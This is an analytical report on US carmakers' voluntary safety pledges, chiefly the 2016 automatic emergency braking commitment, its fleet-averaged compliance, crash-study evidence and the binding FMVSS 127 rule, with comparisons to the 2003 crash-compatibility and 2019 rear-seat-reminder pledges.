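This happened because the target applied to all of a company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds taken together. Suppose a company builds 100 vehicles, 97 of them light and 3 heavy, and fits AEB at the rates General Motors reported, 98% for light vehicles and 6% for heavy ones:

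- Light vehicles with AEB: 97 × 0.98 = 95.06
- Heavy vehicles with AEB: 3 × 0.06 = 0.18
- Total: 95.24 out of 100, or 95.2%

The company narrowly meets the target even though 94% of its heavy vehicles have no AEB. If 4 of every 100 vehicles it built were heavy, with the same AEB rates for light and heavy vehicles, the total would be 94.3% and it would fail.

General Motors fitted AEB to 98% of its lighter vehicles and 6% of its Class 2b vehicles. By the same arithmetic, it could stay above the threshold only if Class 2b vehicles made up less than about 3.3% of its production, or just under 4% if the published percentages had been rounded down. Leaving nearly all of such a small class without AEB hardly lowered the company's average.

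Stellantis had a smaller margin on its light vehicles. It equipped 96% of them and 47% of its heavier Class 2b vehicles, so its average would drop below the 95% target once Class 2b vehicles made up more than about 2% of production. It could have met the target by equipping a few more light vehicles instead of the heavy ones.

On 2 December 2026 IIHS announced that Stellantis had reported, in a filing to the public docket, AEB on 100% of the heavier Class 2b vehicles it built between September 2025 and August 2026. Stellantis was the last company to meet the target for these vehicles. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had met it earlier, and the other 15 companies build no Class 2b vehicles for the American market.

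In that announcement, IIHS used "met" to refer to an automaker's whole fleet. It said Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis had equipped all their vehicles with automatic emergency braking. It gave no current figures for Ford or General Motors, so their latest published shares are the 78% and 6% from 2023.

General Motors' share has almost certainly risen a good deal since then. According to GM Authority, AEB was optional on its heavy-duty Silverado and Sierra pickups through the 2023 model year and became standard for 2024. But when IIHS tested commercial vehicles in October 2026, it found that the Chevrolet Express 2500 and GMC Savana 2500 vans had no AEB in model years 2025 to 2027 and offered only forward collision warning, as an option. GM Envolve, the company's fleet business, lists a maximum weight rating of 8,600 pounds for these vans, which puts them in Class 2b.

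General Motors therefore still sells vehicles in this class that cannot brake by themselves. If the pledge had set a separate 95% target for Class 2b, the company could have met it only if vehicles without AEB, including these vans, were at most 5% of its production in the class. Ford's position is less clear. Its share rose by only about three points between 2021 and 2023, and in December 2026 IIHS did not list it among the companies that had equipped all their Class 2b vehicles.

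## What the braking pledge did for safety, and what a binding rule would add

A company's report that 98% of its vehicles have AEB doesn't show whether AEB prevents crashes. Researchers measure that by comparing police reports on cars with and without it, and both main research programmes have found that AEB roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the back of other vehicles. It is much less certain how much of this benefit came from the pledge, because AEB was already spreading and safety ratings also encouraged carmakers to fit it.

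### What AEB does in real crashes

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS made the first estimate from American police reports. According to the trade publication Automotive Fleet, she used crashes from 22 states between 2010 and 2014. She studied Acura, Honda, Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo models on which front crash prevention was optional, so she could compare similar cars with and without it. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) initially estimated that the systems reduced rear-end crashes by about 40%. After Cicchino added Fiat Chrysler vehicles and another year of crashes from some states, the estimate rose to 50%, and to 56% for rear-end crashes that injured someone. Systems that only warned the driver cut rear-end crashes by 27% and those with injuries by 20%. A later IIHS study found that AEB reduced pickups' rear-end crashes by 43%, according to Fortune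 (2022).

The largest dataset belongs to the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their records. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) presents results from 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Later that year, PARTS used the same data to study injuries in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). For that study, nine carmakers supplied build records for model years 2015 to 2023, and researchers used vehicle identification numbers to match them to police reports from 16 states.

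The researchers did not know how far each car had been driven, and cars that are driven more crash more. As a substitute for distance, they used how often cars with and without AEB were hit from behind, since a car's own AEB should have little effect on that. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle ahead 1,000 times and were hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead 500 times and were hit from behind 1,000 times. The ratios are 1.0 and 0.5, so AEB would have cut front-to-rear crashes by half. PARTS then adjusted for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, speed limit, type of vehicle and other factors.

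By model year 2020 few cars lacked AEB, and new cars tend to crash less for reasons other than AEB. PARTS also corrected for this in newer cars. It measured how crash rates changed from one model year to the next among cars without AEB from 2015 to 2019, assumed the trend had continued, and subtracted it.

| Crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear, all | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7 |
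| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8 |
| Front-to-rear, fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6 to 13.2 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists, fatal or serious injury | 10.0% | 1.5 to 17.8 |

The last two rows are for pedestrian AEB, which also brakes for people outside vehicles and which the pledge did not require.

The method may overstate the benefit of AEB if cars that brake suddenly by themselves are hit from behind more often, because that would raise the number of control crashes among cars with AEB. This flaw can't be large, because PARTS has also made the comparison with actual mileage, and NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that this gave a reduction of 50%, against 48% from the crash-based method.

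The estimates are less informative about deaths. PARTS tried to analyse fatal crashes separately, but there were too few for stable results. Its data also showed what equipment each car had when it left the factory, but not whether the driver had since switched it off. AEB worked less well in bad weather, in fleet vehicles and in full-size pickups, and heavier pickups and vans were the last to get it.

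Carmakers have a lot of say in this research. The Department of Transportation pays for PARTS, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation holds and analyzes the data, but the partners decide by consensus what to study. Each carmaker has one vote, as does NHTSA, so any one of them could block a project. IIHS independently reached a similar figure, so there is little reason to distrust the headline result. The arrangement matters more for what PARTS leaves out. It publishes only pooled results, and it required vehicles from at least three companies in each class so that nobody could pick out one maker's cars, which means buyers can't learn from it whose AEB works best.

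PARTS also did not test the pledge's low-speed minimum standard, which many systems far exceeded. AEB systems improved over time, reducing all front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% in model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in 2021 to 2023. These figures measure the systems carmakers chose to build, and a fleet built only to the pledge's standard would probably have done worse.

### What IIHS projected for the pledge

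In March 2016 IIHS estimated that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by making AEB standard three years sooner than a rule could. It later raised the projection to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. Both figures are projections, though people sometimes quote such numbers as results. IIHS made the first before any company had filed a report, and it gave no tally of crashes prevented when it announced the final milestone in December 2026.

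Either projection is small compared with the total number of rear-end crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. If three years bring 6.6 million such crashes, preventing 28,000 of them is a reduction of about 0.4%. Cicchino had estimated that AEB could have prevented 700,000 crashes in 2013 if every vehicle on the road had it, but a pledge about new cars takes many years to change the whole fleet.

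Slow turnover accounts for only part of the difference. To estimate what a three-year head start is worth, IIHS had to assume how many new cars would have had AEB in those years anyway. NHTSA did not give that assumption when it cited the projection, but rough arithmetic can recover something like it. Take 260 million light vehicles on American roads and 16 million new ones a year, both approximate figures, and suppose that none of the new ones would have had AEB without the pledge:

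- 2.2 million rear-end crashes a year among 260 million vehicles is about 8.5 for every 1,000 vehicles.
- AEB prevents half of them, or about 4.2 for every 1,000 vehicles a year.
- Three years of production is 48 million vehicles, on the road for an average of 1.5 years by the end of the period. That makes 72 million vehicle-years.
- 72 million × 4.2 ÷ 1,000 is about 300,000 crashes prevented.

IIHS's first figure was less than a tenth of this, and its later one about a seventh. IIHS may have assumed much weaker systems than the ones Cicchino studied. More likely, it expected most of those cars to have AEB even without the pledge. If so, IIHS, which helped broker the pledge, was crediting it with a fairly small additional effect.

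### How much AEB the pledge added

The crash studies can't show what the pledge did for safety, because they compare cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB) and don't examine why a car had it. Isolating the pledge's effect requires a comparison with cars, features or countries that it did not affect.

Comparing AEB installation before and after 2016 cannot separate the pledge's effect from that of NHTSA's ratings programme. The agency added the two braking functions to the programme in November 2015, between the first announcement of the pledge and the signing of the letters. A month later it proposed letting them raise a car's overall score. In its January 2017 notice in the Federal Register, NHTSA reported that monitoring of the pledge had shown "an upturn in the rate of AEB installation", but the ratings, the pledge or both could have caused any change in the trend after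 2016. NHTSA itself described the pledge as magnifying the effect of the ratings.

Other countries also make poor comparisons for judging what would have happened without the pledge. Europe and Japan made AEB compulsory on new models while the American pledge was running, so their results show the effect of a law alongside ratings. Canada shares too many models with the United States, and its transport ministry attended the working group's meetings.

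Features without a pledge are more informative. PARTS also tracks how many new vehicles have each of 14 driver assistance features. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag, 94% of model year 2023 vehicles had AEB and 92% had lane departure warning, which alerts a driver who drifts out of lane. Carmakers had promised nothing about lane departure warning. MITRE lists pedestrian AEB, also outside the pledge, among the five features above 90%. No feature had passed 75% in PARTS's 2021 report, so all five rose quickly.

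Taken at face value, that leaves the pledge responsible for about two percentage points, which is probably an underestimate. Lane departure warning and pedestrian AEB can use the same forward-facing camera as ordinary AEB, so a company that fitted the camera for the pledge could add them at little extra cost, and the pledge may have helped to spread them too. Blind spot warning would make a cleaner comparison because it relies on sensors at the back of the car. Four of the 14 features had not passed 50% by 2023, so carmakers were not simply adding every feature to every car.

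The strongest evidence that the pledge mattered is the sharp rise at General Motors, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover in 2023, the year that counted for the pledge. If each had changed as much in 2023 as in 2022, General Motors would have reached 88% instead of 98%, Porsche 81% instead of 96%, Jaguar Land Rover 90% instead of 99%, and Maserati about 70% instead of 96%. At General Motors, which built nearly 2.8 million light vehicles in 2017, that ten-point difference is more than a quarter of a million vehicles a year.

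This extrapolation is a crude estimate of what would have happened without the pledge. Parts shortages in 2021 and 2022 may have delayed equipment that companies had already planned, which would exaggerate the final jump. The pledge may also have pushed the companies in earlier years, an effect the extrapolation leaves out. But it is hard to explain why four slow companies all crossed 95% in the last permitted year without the deadline.

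The record on heavier pickups and vans is similar. In 2023, General Motors was leaving AEB off nearly all of them, which it could do and still meet its target. Stellantis had less room to do this, and went from 47% to 100% by the last deadline. Redesigns may explain some of that increase, but it fits a pattern in which companies did what the pledge made them do.

The pledge probably made little difference at Tesla, Mercedes-Benz or Volvo, but it probably led perhaps half a dozen other companies to add automatic emergency braking to their last models a year or more sooner than they otherwise would have. That would have prevented a modest number of crashes, roughly in line with what IIHS projected.

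### Why NHTSA refused to write a rule in 2017

The three advocacy groups that petitioned NHTSA in January 2016 wanted stronger equipment as well as a legal requirement. They asked the agency to include every test it had adopted or planned for its ratings, at the same speeds, and to explain any it left out. They argued that the technology was mature enough for a rule, since NHTSA had studied it at length and had already agreed to start work on a similar rule for heavy trucks. They wrote again in May to ask for a decision, and NHTSA denied the petition in January 2017.

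The agency's claim that a rule would take up to three years longer was plausible. The agency wrote that rulemaking and the preceding research often took six to ten years to reach full effect in new vehicles. Work begun in early 2016 would have finished between 2022 and 2026, and the pledge's main deadline was at the early end of that range.

NHTSA's claim that it had no evidence of a market failure was weaker. It relied on the fact that manufacturers were offering AEB, which is weak evidence that the market was working. A driver who buys better brakes also protects the people in the car ahead, and economists usually expect buyers to pay too little for benefits that go to strangers. NHTSA accepted a version of this argument in 2024, when it wrote that its experience with ratings might not apply to pedestrian AEB because the system protects someone outside the vehicle.

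NHTSA predicted that the ratings and the pledge would do about as much good as a rule, and said the petitioners had not shown otherwise. This put the burden of proof on the petitioners. NHTSA denied the petition without prejudice, so a later rule remained possible.

### What the 2024 rule requires

In the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law of November 2021, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles, so NHTSA could no longer choose whether to issue a rule. The agency published a proposal in June 2023 and a final rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, in May 2024.

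By then NHTSA had changed its mind about what the voluntary measures could do. It credited the pledge with bringing AEB to about 90% of the light vehicles built in 2022, but found that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage occurred in crashes at speeds above 25 mph, the highest speed in the pledge's braking test. NHTSA's ratings programme had not made up for this shortfall. Only about 65% of new vehicles met the programme's tests, even though the agency had been recommending AEB to buyers since model year 2018. NHTSA also noted that electronic stability control and rear-view systems had reached only about 70% of vehicles while they were part of the ratings.

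| | 2016 pledge | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a vehicle ahead | Slow the car by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact, in tests at up to 62 mph |
| Driver brakes too gently | Not covered | System must add braking force |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Avoid contact, in daylight and darkness |
| Vehicles | 95% of each company's production, with exemptions | All new light vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
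| Deadline for large manufacturers | August 2023, or August 2026 with heavier vehicles included | September 2029 (NHTSA has proposed September 2031) |
| If a company falls short | No legal penalty | Fines and recalls |

The biggest change may be that the rule requires cars to avoid contact, not just slow down. A car that meets the pledge can still hit the vehicle ahead at 20 mph, but any contact in the rule's test is a failure. NHTSA proposed testing at up to 50 mph when the driver does nothing and up to 62 mph when the driver brakes. It also proposed tests for false alarms and a warning light for malfunctions, and it kept most of its proposal in the final version. The system must also work beyond the test speeds, braking for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, according to Perez (2026) in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New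 Cars*.

The pedestrian requirement addresses a larger number of deaths. In 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, while motor vehicle crashes of all kinds killed 6,272 pedestrians. About 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, which is why the requirement includes night tests.

NHTSA expects the rule each year to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries. This is also a projection, made by an agency defending its own rule. It isn't directly comparable with IIHS's projection for the pledge, because IIHS estimated the benefit of getting basic AEB into cars sooner, while NHTSA estimated the benefit of better AEB. Still, NHTSA's injury figure for one year is twice what IIHS first expected from the pledge over three years.

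The pedestrian part of the estimate is more doubtful. In the rule, NHTSA cited an IIHS finding that pedestrian AEB reduced pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%, but PARTS, which studied more recent cars, found a reduction of 8.5%. A supporter of the rule could argue that the low figure is why cars need a tougher standard, since current systems miss most of the people they ought to stop for, while a carmaker could answer that it shows how much the technology still has to improve.

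### Objections, litigation and delay

The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the braking rule and then challenged it in court. The main disputes were whether braking systems could reliably avoid contact at the higher speeds the rule required, and whether cars tuned to pass its tests would brake hard when drivers did not expect it. In its November 2024 reply to the petitions, NHTSA clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in one of the pedestrian tests, and denied the other requests.

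The new administration delayed even those corrections (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2025). In April 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) described automakers as "in limbo" about when the rule would take effect and in what form.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the rule by two years, to September 2031 for large manufacturers and September 2032 for small ones. "The technology has not progressed as much as expected," said its administrator, Jonathan Morrison. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false alarms, the dangers of unexpected braking, and whether the rule was practicable, so it may change other parts of the rule as well as the date.

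This is awkward for NHTSA, which in 2024 called the higher standard practicable because many models from 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided both the vehicle ahead and the pedestrian dummy, even at speeds above those in its ratings tests. Both findings can be true. Many cars can pass some of the harder tests several times, but few can pass all of them every time, as a binding standard requires of every car on sale.

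Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, called the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It pointed out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the industry had more than five years to prepare. The 90% figure is weak evidence, because most of those cars have AEB that wasn't designed to meet the new standard. The argument about time is stronger, because three years remained before the original deadline and NHTSA could have waited for fuller test results before extending it by two years.

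### Speed against strength

Once under way, the binding rule was originally due to take only about 16 months longer than the pledge. The pledge's letters went into the docket in March 2016, and its first production year began about six and a half years later, in September 2022. The rule's original deadline was just under eight years after the law of November 2021. If NHTSA's proposed delay goes through, the difference will be a little over three years, close to what the agency predicted in 2017, but the rule requires much more demanding equipment.

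Most of the seven-year gap between the pledge's 2022 date and the rule's original 2029 deadline arose because NHTSA started late. It could have begun in 2016, but it waited, partly because of the pledge. A rule written then would probably have been weaker than FMVSS 127, since the technology was less developed, and it might have required tests that soon became outdated. But it could have included the tests that the petitioners took from NHTSA's own ratings, some of which were stricter than the pledge's. The agency could also have accepted the pledge's early start and worked on a rule at the same time, since nothing in the letters prevented this, but it did not do so until Congress told it to.

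Safety ratings have also encouraged automakers to improve their systems in the meantime. IIHS introduced its first pedestrian test in 2019 and later added a nighttime one. In 2024 it introduced a higher-speed test that also checks whether the car brakes for a motorcycle and a semitrailer. IIHS partly credits its tests for today's better systems, many of which far exceed the pledge's standard. It is judging its own influence, and the technology was improving anyway. But PARTS's crash data also show AEB improving through model year 2023, and the pledge gave companies no reason to keep improving systems that already met its standard.

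The pledge covered heavy pickups and vans, but IIHS did not rate their crash avoidance until October 2026, when many did badly. The lack of earlier ratings can't fully explain these results, because heavy vehicles are also harder to stop and sell largely to businesses. Still, the results suggest that the pledge alone was not enough to produce good automatic emergency braking.

A tester can tighten its criteria quickly, as IIHS did, but it can't force companies to meet them. NHTSA has been slower to update even its own ratings. In December 2024 it decided to add pedestrian AEB and stricter braking requirements from model year 2026, then postponed them by a year (NHTSA, 2025). The pledge's last deadline has passed, and carmakers face no binding federal requirement for AEB until 2029 at the earliest. Before then, a company could drop AEB from a model without breaking any law, though it might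 lose some customers.

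## Two other American safety pledges: crash compatibility and rear seat reminders

Nearly the same group of carmakers made two other joint promises, one before the braking pledge and one after it. In December 2003 they committed to making pickups and SUVs less dangerous to the cars they hit. In September 2019 they committed to equipping cars with reminders to check the back seat, so that fewer parents would leave a child in a hot car. Researchers have measured deaths in crashes with vehicles that met the 2003 terms. The industry has reported on the 2019 pledge mostly by counting models that have the reminders, which does not show how many cars have them.

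### What carmakers promised in 2003

When two cars collide head-on, the beams behind their bumpers meet and crumple, absorbing much of the energy. In the 1990s many SUVs and pickups sat so high that their beams missed those of a car. In February 2003, in response to criticism of SUVs, IIHS and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, the industry's main lobbying group, wrote to NHTSA promising to work on the problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Foreign Automakers Agree to Improve SUV Safety Standards* (2003). Congress also had a bill pending, and the trade magazine Work Truck, citing USA Today, reported that the industry's plan would take effect at least a year earlier than the bill would have required.

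Fifteen companies signed: BMW, DaimlerChrysler, Ford, General Motors, Honda, Hyundai, Isuzu, Kia, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Nissan, Subaru, Suzuki, Toyota and Volkswagen. They accounted for "virtually 100 percent" of American sales, according to the announcement in The Auto Channel's *Automakers Enhance Occupant Safety With New Voluntary Commitment* (2003).

The first half of the pledge dealt with the height of front structures on SUVs, pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds. It used the federal bumper zone for cars, which runs from 16 to 20 inches above the road. Greenwell (2012), in *Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement*, describes two ways to comply. Under the first, at least half of the truck's main energy-absorbing structure had to overlap at least half of the bumper zone. Take a pickup whose front rails are 6 inches tall and start 17 inches above the road.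 The rails overlap the zone by 3 inches, which is half of their own height and three quarters of the zone, so the pickup passes. If its maker raises it by one inch, only a third of the rail overlaps the zone, and it fails. (A structure more than 8 inches tall had to cover the whole zone.)

A truck that failed this test could still comply by adding a second structure, sometimes called a blocker beam, with a lower edge no higher than the bottom of the zone. A company could therefore keep selling a high-riding pickup without redesigning its frame.

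The second half of the pledge aimed to protect people's heads when another vehicle hits the side of theirs. NHTSA gave the exact terms in *Regulatory, Research and Technological Developments*, a section of its May 2004 proposal for a binding side-impact rule. The Head Injury Criterion is a score calculated from the acceleration of a crash dummy's head over a few hundredths of a second, and higher scores mean worse injuries. A vehicle could qualify at first by scoring 1,000 or less in a sideways crash into a pole, or 779 or less in an IIHS test that drives a wheeled barrier into its side. The two limits are not comparable because the tests use different dummies and time intervals. In practice, companies would pass by fitting side airbags that cover the head.

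| | By 1 September 2007 | By 1 September 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Front structures (SUVs, pickups and vans up to 10,000 pounds) | No target | 100% |
| Head protection (cars and light trucks up to 8,500 pounds) | 50% of each company's production, by either test | 100%, by the IIHS test |

Unlike the braking pledge, this one had an interim target, at least for head protection. The announcement described it as half of all vehicles the participating companies offered, which could mean an industry average, but NHTSA said the target applied to each company.

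### What "100 percent" covered

On 27 August 2009, five days before the deadline, the trade associations announced that 100% of each company's "applicable" vehicles met the criteria (The Auto Channel, *Automakers Achieve Enhanced Safety with Voluntary Commitment's September 1st Milestone*, 2009). Companies could leave out models they built in small numbers, as well as any vehicle that they judged could not meet the criteria for practical reasons and would otherwise have to be withdrawn from the market. NHTSA quoted this second exclusion in its side-impact rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact* (2007).

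A company that excluded a tenth of its trucks could therefore have reported the same 100% as one that excluded none. The announcement gave no count of excluded vehicles and no figures for each company. Greenwell wrote that manufacturers had self-certified all model year 2010 light trucks to the agreement, which suggests that few trucks were excluded, but this evidence also comes from the manufacturers themselves.

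The associations had said in 2003 that manufacturers would publicly release information on the vehicles that met the criteria, and some did so at once. Honda announced that all its 2004 light trucks already complied, so it did not have to change them to meet the front-structure target. It had made less progress on head protection. According to Work Truck's *All 2004 Honda and Acura light trucks comply*, side-curtain airbags that met the first-phase criteria were standard or optional on models that made up about 20% of its North American sales. The share of vehicles sold with them was lower, since some buyers would have declined the option.

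### Whether aligned front structures saved lives

Engineers on the industry's working group had some evidence from crash tests. *Enhanced Vehicle Collision Compatibility* (Verma, 2007) describes tests in which General Motors drove a car at 58 mph into a stationary light truck, with and without the added beam. With the beam, the truck's structure did not push nearly as far into the car's cabin. But in a computer simulation of an SUV at its normal height, adding a similar structure increased the intrusion into the car by an average of 51%. Verma therefore suggests that designers may need to plan such beams together with the rest of the front end.

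IIHS researchers then studied real deaths. They asked carmakers which SUVs and pickups from model years 2000 to 2003 already met the height criteria, and compared car drivers' deaths in collisions with those vehicles to deaths in collisions with others of similar weight. Work Truck's *Design Changes Help Reduce Deaths in Vehicles Struck by SUVs, Pickups* (2006) reported an early estimate that the risk of death was 47% to 48% lower when the SUV that hit the side of a car met the criteria. By 2007 the estimate for such crashes was 30%. When the researchers published the study in 2008, they put the reduction at 19% for SUVs and pickups together.

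For its own evaluation, NHTSA used data from real crashes and commissioned no new crash tests. Greenwell, who worked for the agency, studied truck models that had certified between model years 2001 and 2007, and compared each model's last three years before certification with its first three certified years. The Toyota Tacoma, for example, certified in model year 2005, so he compared Tacomas from 2002 to 2004 with those from 2005 to 2007, using crashes from 2006 to 2010 for both groups. He then divided the number of deaths in cars that collided with these trucks by the number of trucks registered. The annual rate was 48.67 deaths per million registered trucks for the earlier group and 44.80 for the certified group, which is 8% lower.

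| Reduction in deaths in the car | SUVs and pickups | SUVs | Pickups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, front-to-front | 19%* | 16% | 20% |
| IIHS, front to driver's side | 19%* | 30% | 10% |
| Greenwell, all two-vehicle crashes | 8.0%* | 17.5%* | −4.9% |
| Greenwell, front-to-front | 11.3% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| Greenwell, front-to-side | 13.0%* | 23.9%* | −0.3% |

A minus sign means deaths rose, and an asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level. Verma gave the IIHS results for SUVs and pickups separately, without significance tests.

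The two studies roughly agree about SUVs and disagree about pickups. IIHS compared different models with one another, so its result could reflect other differences between them. Greenwell avoided that problem by comparing each model with its own earlier version, but his result could reflect other design changes, because carmakers often change many things when they redesign a vehicle. He also worried about vehicle age, since the certified trucks were newer. When he narrowed the comparison to one model year on either side of certification, the reduction for SUVs shrank to 11% and was no longer statistically significant.

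Greenwell also counted how many models had improved, so that a few bestsellers could not determine the result. Car occupants' death rates fell for 34 of 57 models and rose for 23, a split that chance could explain. Among SUVs alone, 25 of 36 improved, which is less likely to be due to chance. He could not explain why pickups did so much worse. Most of the SUVs had frames similar to those of pickups, and those SUVs still showed an 18% reduction. He concluded that there was "some evidence" that the agreement had reduced deaths, but not conclusive proof.

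IIHS has been more confident about the compatibility pledge, which it helped to broker. Its *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants* (2019) reports that, allowing for the number of each on the road, SUVs were 132% more likely than cars to be in a crash that killed the driver of another car in 1989–92, 59% more likely in 2009–12 and 28% more likely in 2013–16. Joe Nolan, a co-author of the research, said the pledge had largely solved the problem of SUV height and credited most of the later improvement to stronger small cars. Pickups remained about two and a half times as likely as cars to be in a crash that killed the other driver. Among vehicles of 3,500 to 4,000 pounds, pickups were only 23% more likely to be in such a crash, so weight, which the pledge did not address, probably explains much of the danger.

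Lower front ends probably saved lives in crashes with SUVs, but the studies cannot show how many of those front ends would have stayed high without the pledge. The vehicles in the first IIHS study all came from model years 2000 to 2003, so their makers had chosen the safer design before the pledge. About a third of the model variants on Greenwell's list had also met the criteria by model year 2003.

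### How the head-protection promise led to a rule

Side airbags for the head were also spreading quickly before 2003. According to NHTSA's proposal, 0.04% of cars sold in the United States had them in 1998 and 22% had them in 2002. More than three quarters of new cars lacked them that year, so the pledge could still increase their use substantially.

NHTSA proposed its rule five months after the pledge, without waiting to see how much the pledge would achieve. It praised the companies' promise as a way to save lives sooner, but proposed to require more. In 2005 Congress ordered it to finish a side-impact standard. The final rule, issued in 2007, added a test in which the vehicle hits a pole sideways at an angle, used dummies representing a mid-sized man and a small woman, and set limits for injuries to the chest, abdomen and pelvis as well as the head. The phase-in was to start on 1 September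 2009, the day of the pledge's final deadline, but NHTSA later postponed the start by a year.

The pledge seems to have helped NHTSA regulate. The agency had planned to give carmakers four years before phasing in the pole test. In the 2007 rule it cut that to two, after finding that companies planned to install side airbags ahead of the proposed schedule, and it wrote that the pledge had shown these airbags to be feasible across the whole fleet. It forecast that the rule would prevent 311 deaths and 361 serious injuries a year beyond what the companies' existing airbag plans would achieve, at an average cost of $33 a vehicle. But a decade later, the agency treated a pledge on automatic braking as a reason not to start work on a rule.

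### What the 2019 pledge requires

More than 800 American children died of heatstroke in cars between 1998 and mid-2019, often because a parent or caregiver had left them there. On 4 September 2019 two trade associations, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and the Association of Global Automakers, published *Leading Automakers' Commitment to Implement Rear Seat Reminder Systems*, a pledge to remind drivers to check the back seat. It lists 21 participants, including Bugatti, which joined a month later. The associations' members made 98% of the vehicles sold in the United States, according to *Carmakers agree to add rear seat reminders to prevent deaths*. CBS News' *Carmakers to add alerts to prevent child heatstroke deaths* reported that Tesla belonged to neither association and did not take part.

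Much of the rear seat reminder pledge resembles the braking letters. It covers vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, built for the American market, that have a rear seat and a door beside it. Each company committed to making the reminder standard on at least 95% of these vehicles by the production year from September 2024 to August 2025, or by model year 2025 if it preferred. Companies could again exempt emergency vehicles and models close to redesign or retirement.

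Under the equipment requirement, the car must give a distinct combination of sound and visual alerts after the driver switches off the engine if the system "infers, or otherwise determines" that someone may be in the back. The text sets no volume, duration or test procedure, and the alert has to work only "when enabled", which allows for an off switch.

A reminder system may infer that someone is in the back seat, so it doesn't need a sensor there. Many cars use what engineers call door logic. If someone opens a rear door before a trip, the car reminds the driver to check the back seat when the trip ends, whether that person was putting in a child or a bag of shopping. The alert only follows a trip, so a child who climbs into a parked car would not set it off.

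Some companies installed better systems than the pledge required. Butso (2026), in *The technology to prevent hot car deaths exists. Why isn't it standard?*, describes ultrasonic sensors that pick up large movements and newer radar sensors that can detect a child breathing under a blanket. Hyundai introduced an ultrasonic system in 2018, before the pledge, and its luxury brand Genesis added radar in 2022. Buyers generally pay extra for these sensors.

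Several companies were already fitting the basic reminder too. General Motors introduced it on the 2017 GMC Acadia. *Carmakers to add alerts to prevent child heatstroke deaths* (Associated Press, 2019) reported that General Motors had it on all four-door sedans, trucks and SUVs from model year 2019, and that Hyundai had separately promised to make a similar system standard by 2022. The joint pledge probably changed little for these two companies.

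### Why a count of models does not show compliance

The pledge calls for each company to publish, every October from 2022, the names of its models and the proportion of its vehicles in the "Commitment Fleet". This would have given outsiders roughly the same information as the braking reports, but the wording is flawed. The pledge defines the Commitment Fleet as the vehicles a company designates to receive reminders, which must be at least 95% of its covered production. Under a literal reading, a company would have reported at least 95% from the first year, before it had equipped all those cars. The drafters presumably meant companies to report the share of vehicles that had the reminder.

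In its public progress reports, the industry has instead counted the models that offer reminders. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, formed when the two associations combined, announced in November 2024 that reminders were available in 263 models, 22% more than a year earlier and five times as many as in 2019 (Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers* (2024)).

We can infer little about cars from these figures. For example, a company might sell ten models and build 500,000 vehicles a year, 410,000 of one model and 10,000 of each of the other nine.

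| Reminder is standard on | Share of models | Share of vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| The nine slow sellers | 90% | 18% |
| The bestseller only | 10% | 82% |

By model count, the company does nine times better in the first case, though it equips fewer than a quarter as many cars.

The Alliance also did not say how many models were on sale in total. If there were 300, 263 would be 88% of them, but if there were 350, it would be only 75%. The total depends on what counts as a model, and the list behind the announcement, in Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Automakers* of October 2024, is inconsistent. It lists the GMC Yukon, Yukon Denali, Yukon XL and Yukon XL Denali separately but has two cab styles of the Chevrolet Silverado 1500 on one line.

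The count can also rise without any company equipping a larger share of its vehicles. According to a note in the report, the reminder has been standard on all of General Motors' new four-door sedans, SUVs, pickups and crossovers since November 2020. The company has since launched several electric models, including versions of the Chevrolet Blazer and Equinox, and each added an entry to the list even though General Motors was already equipping nearly everything it built.

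A few entries do not belong in a count of standard equipment. According to a note, the reminders on the Ford Transit, the Transit Connect and a police version of the Explorer come with optional equipment. The list also includes the Volkswagen Jetta, which got the feature only from model year 2025. These cases suggest that nobody checked the list closely against the pledge's definition.

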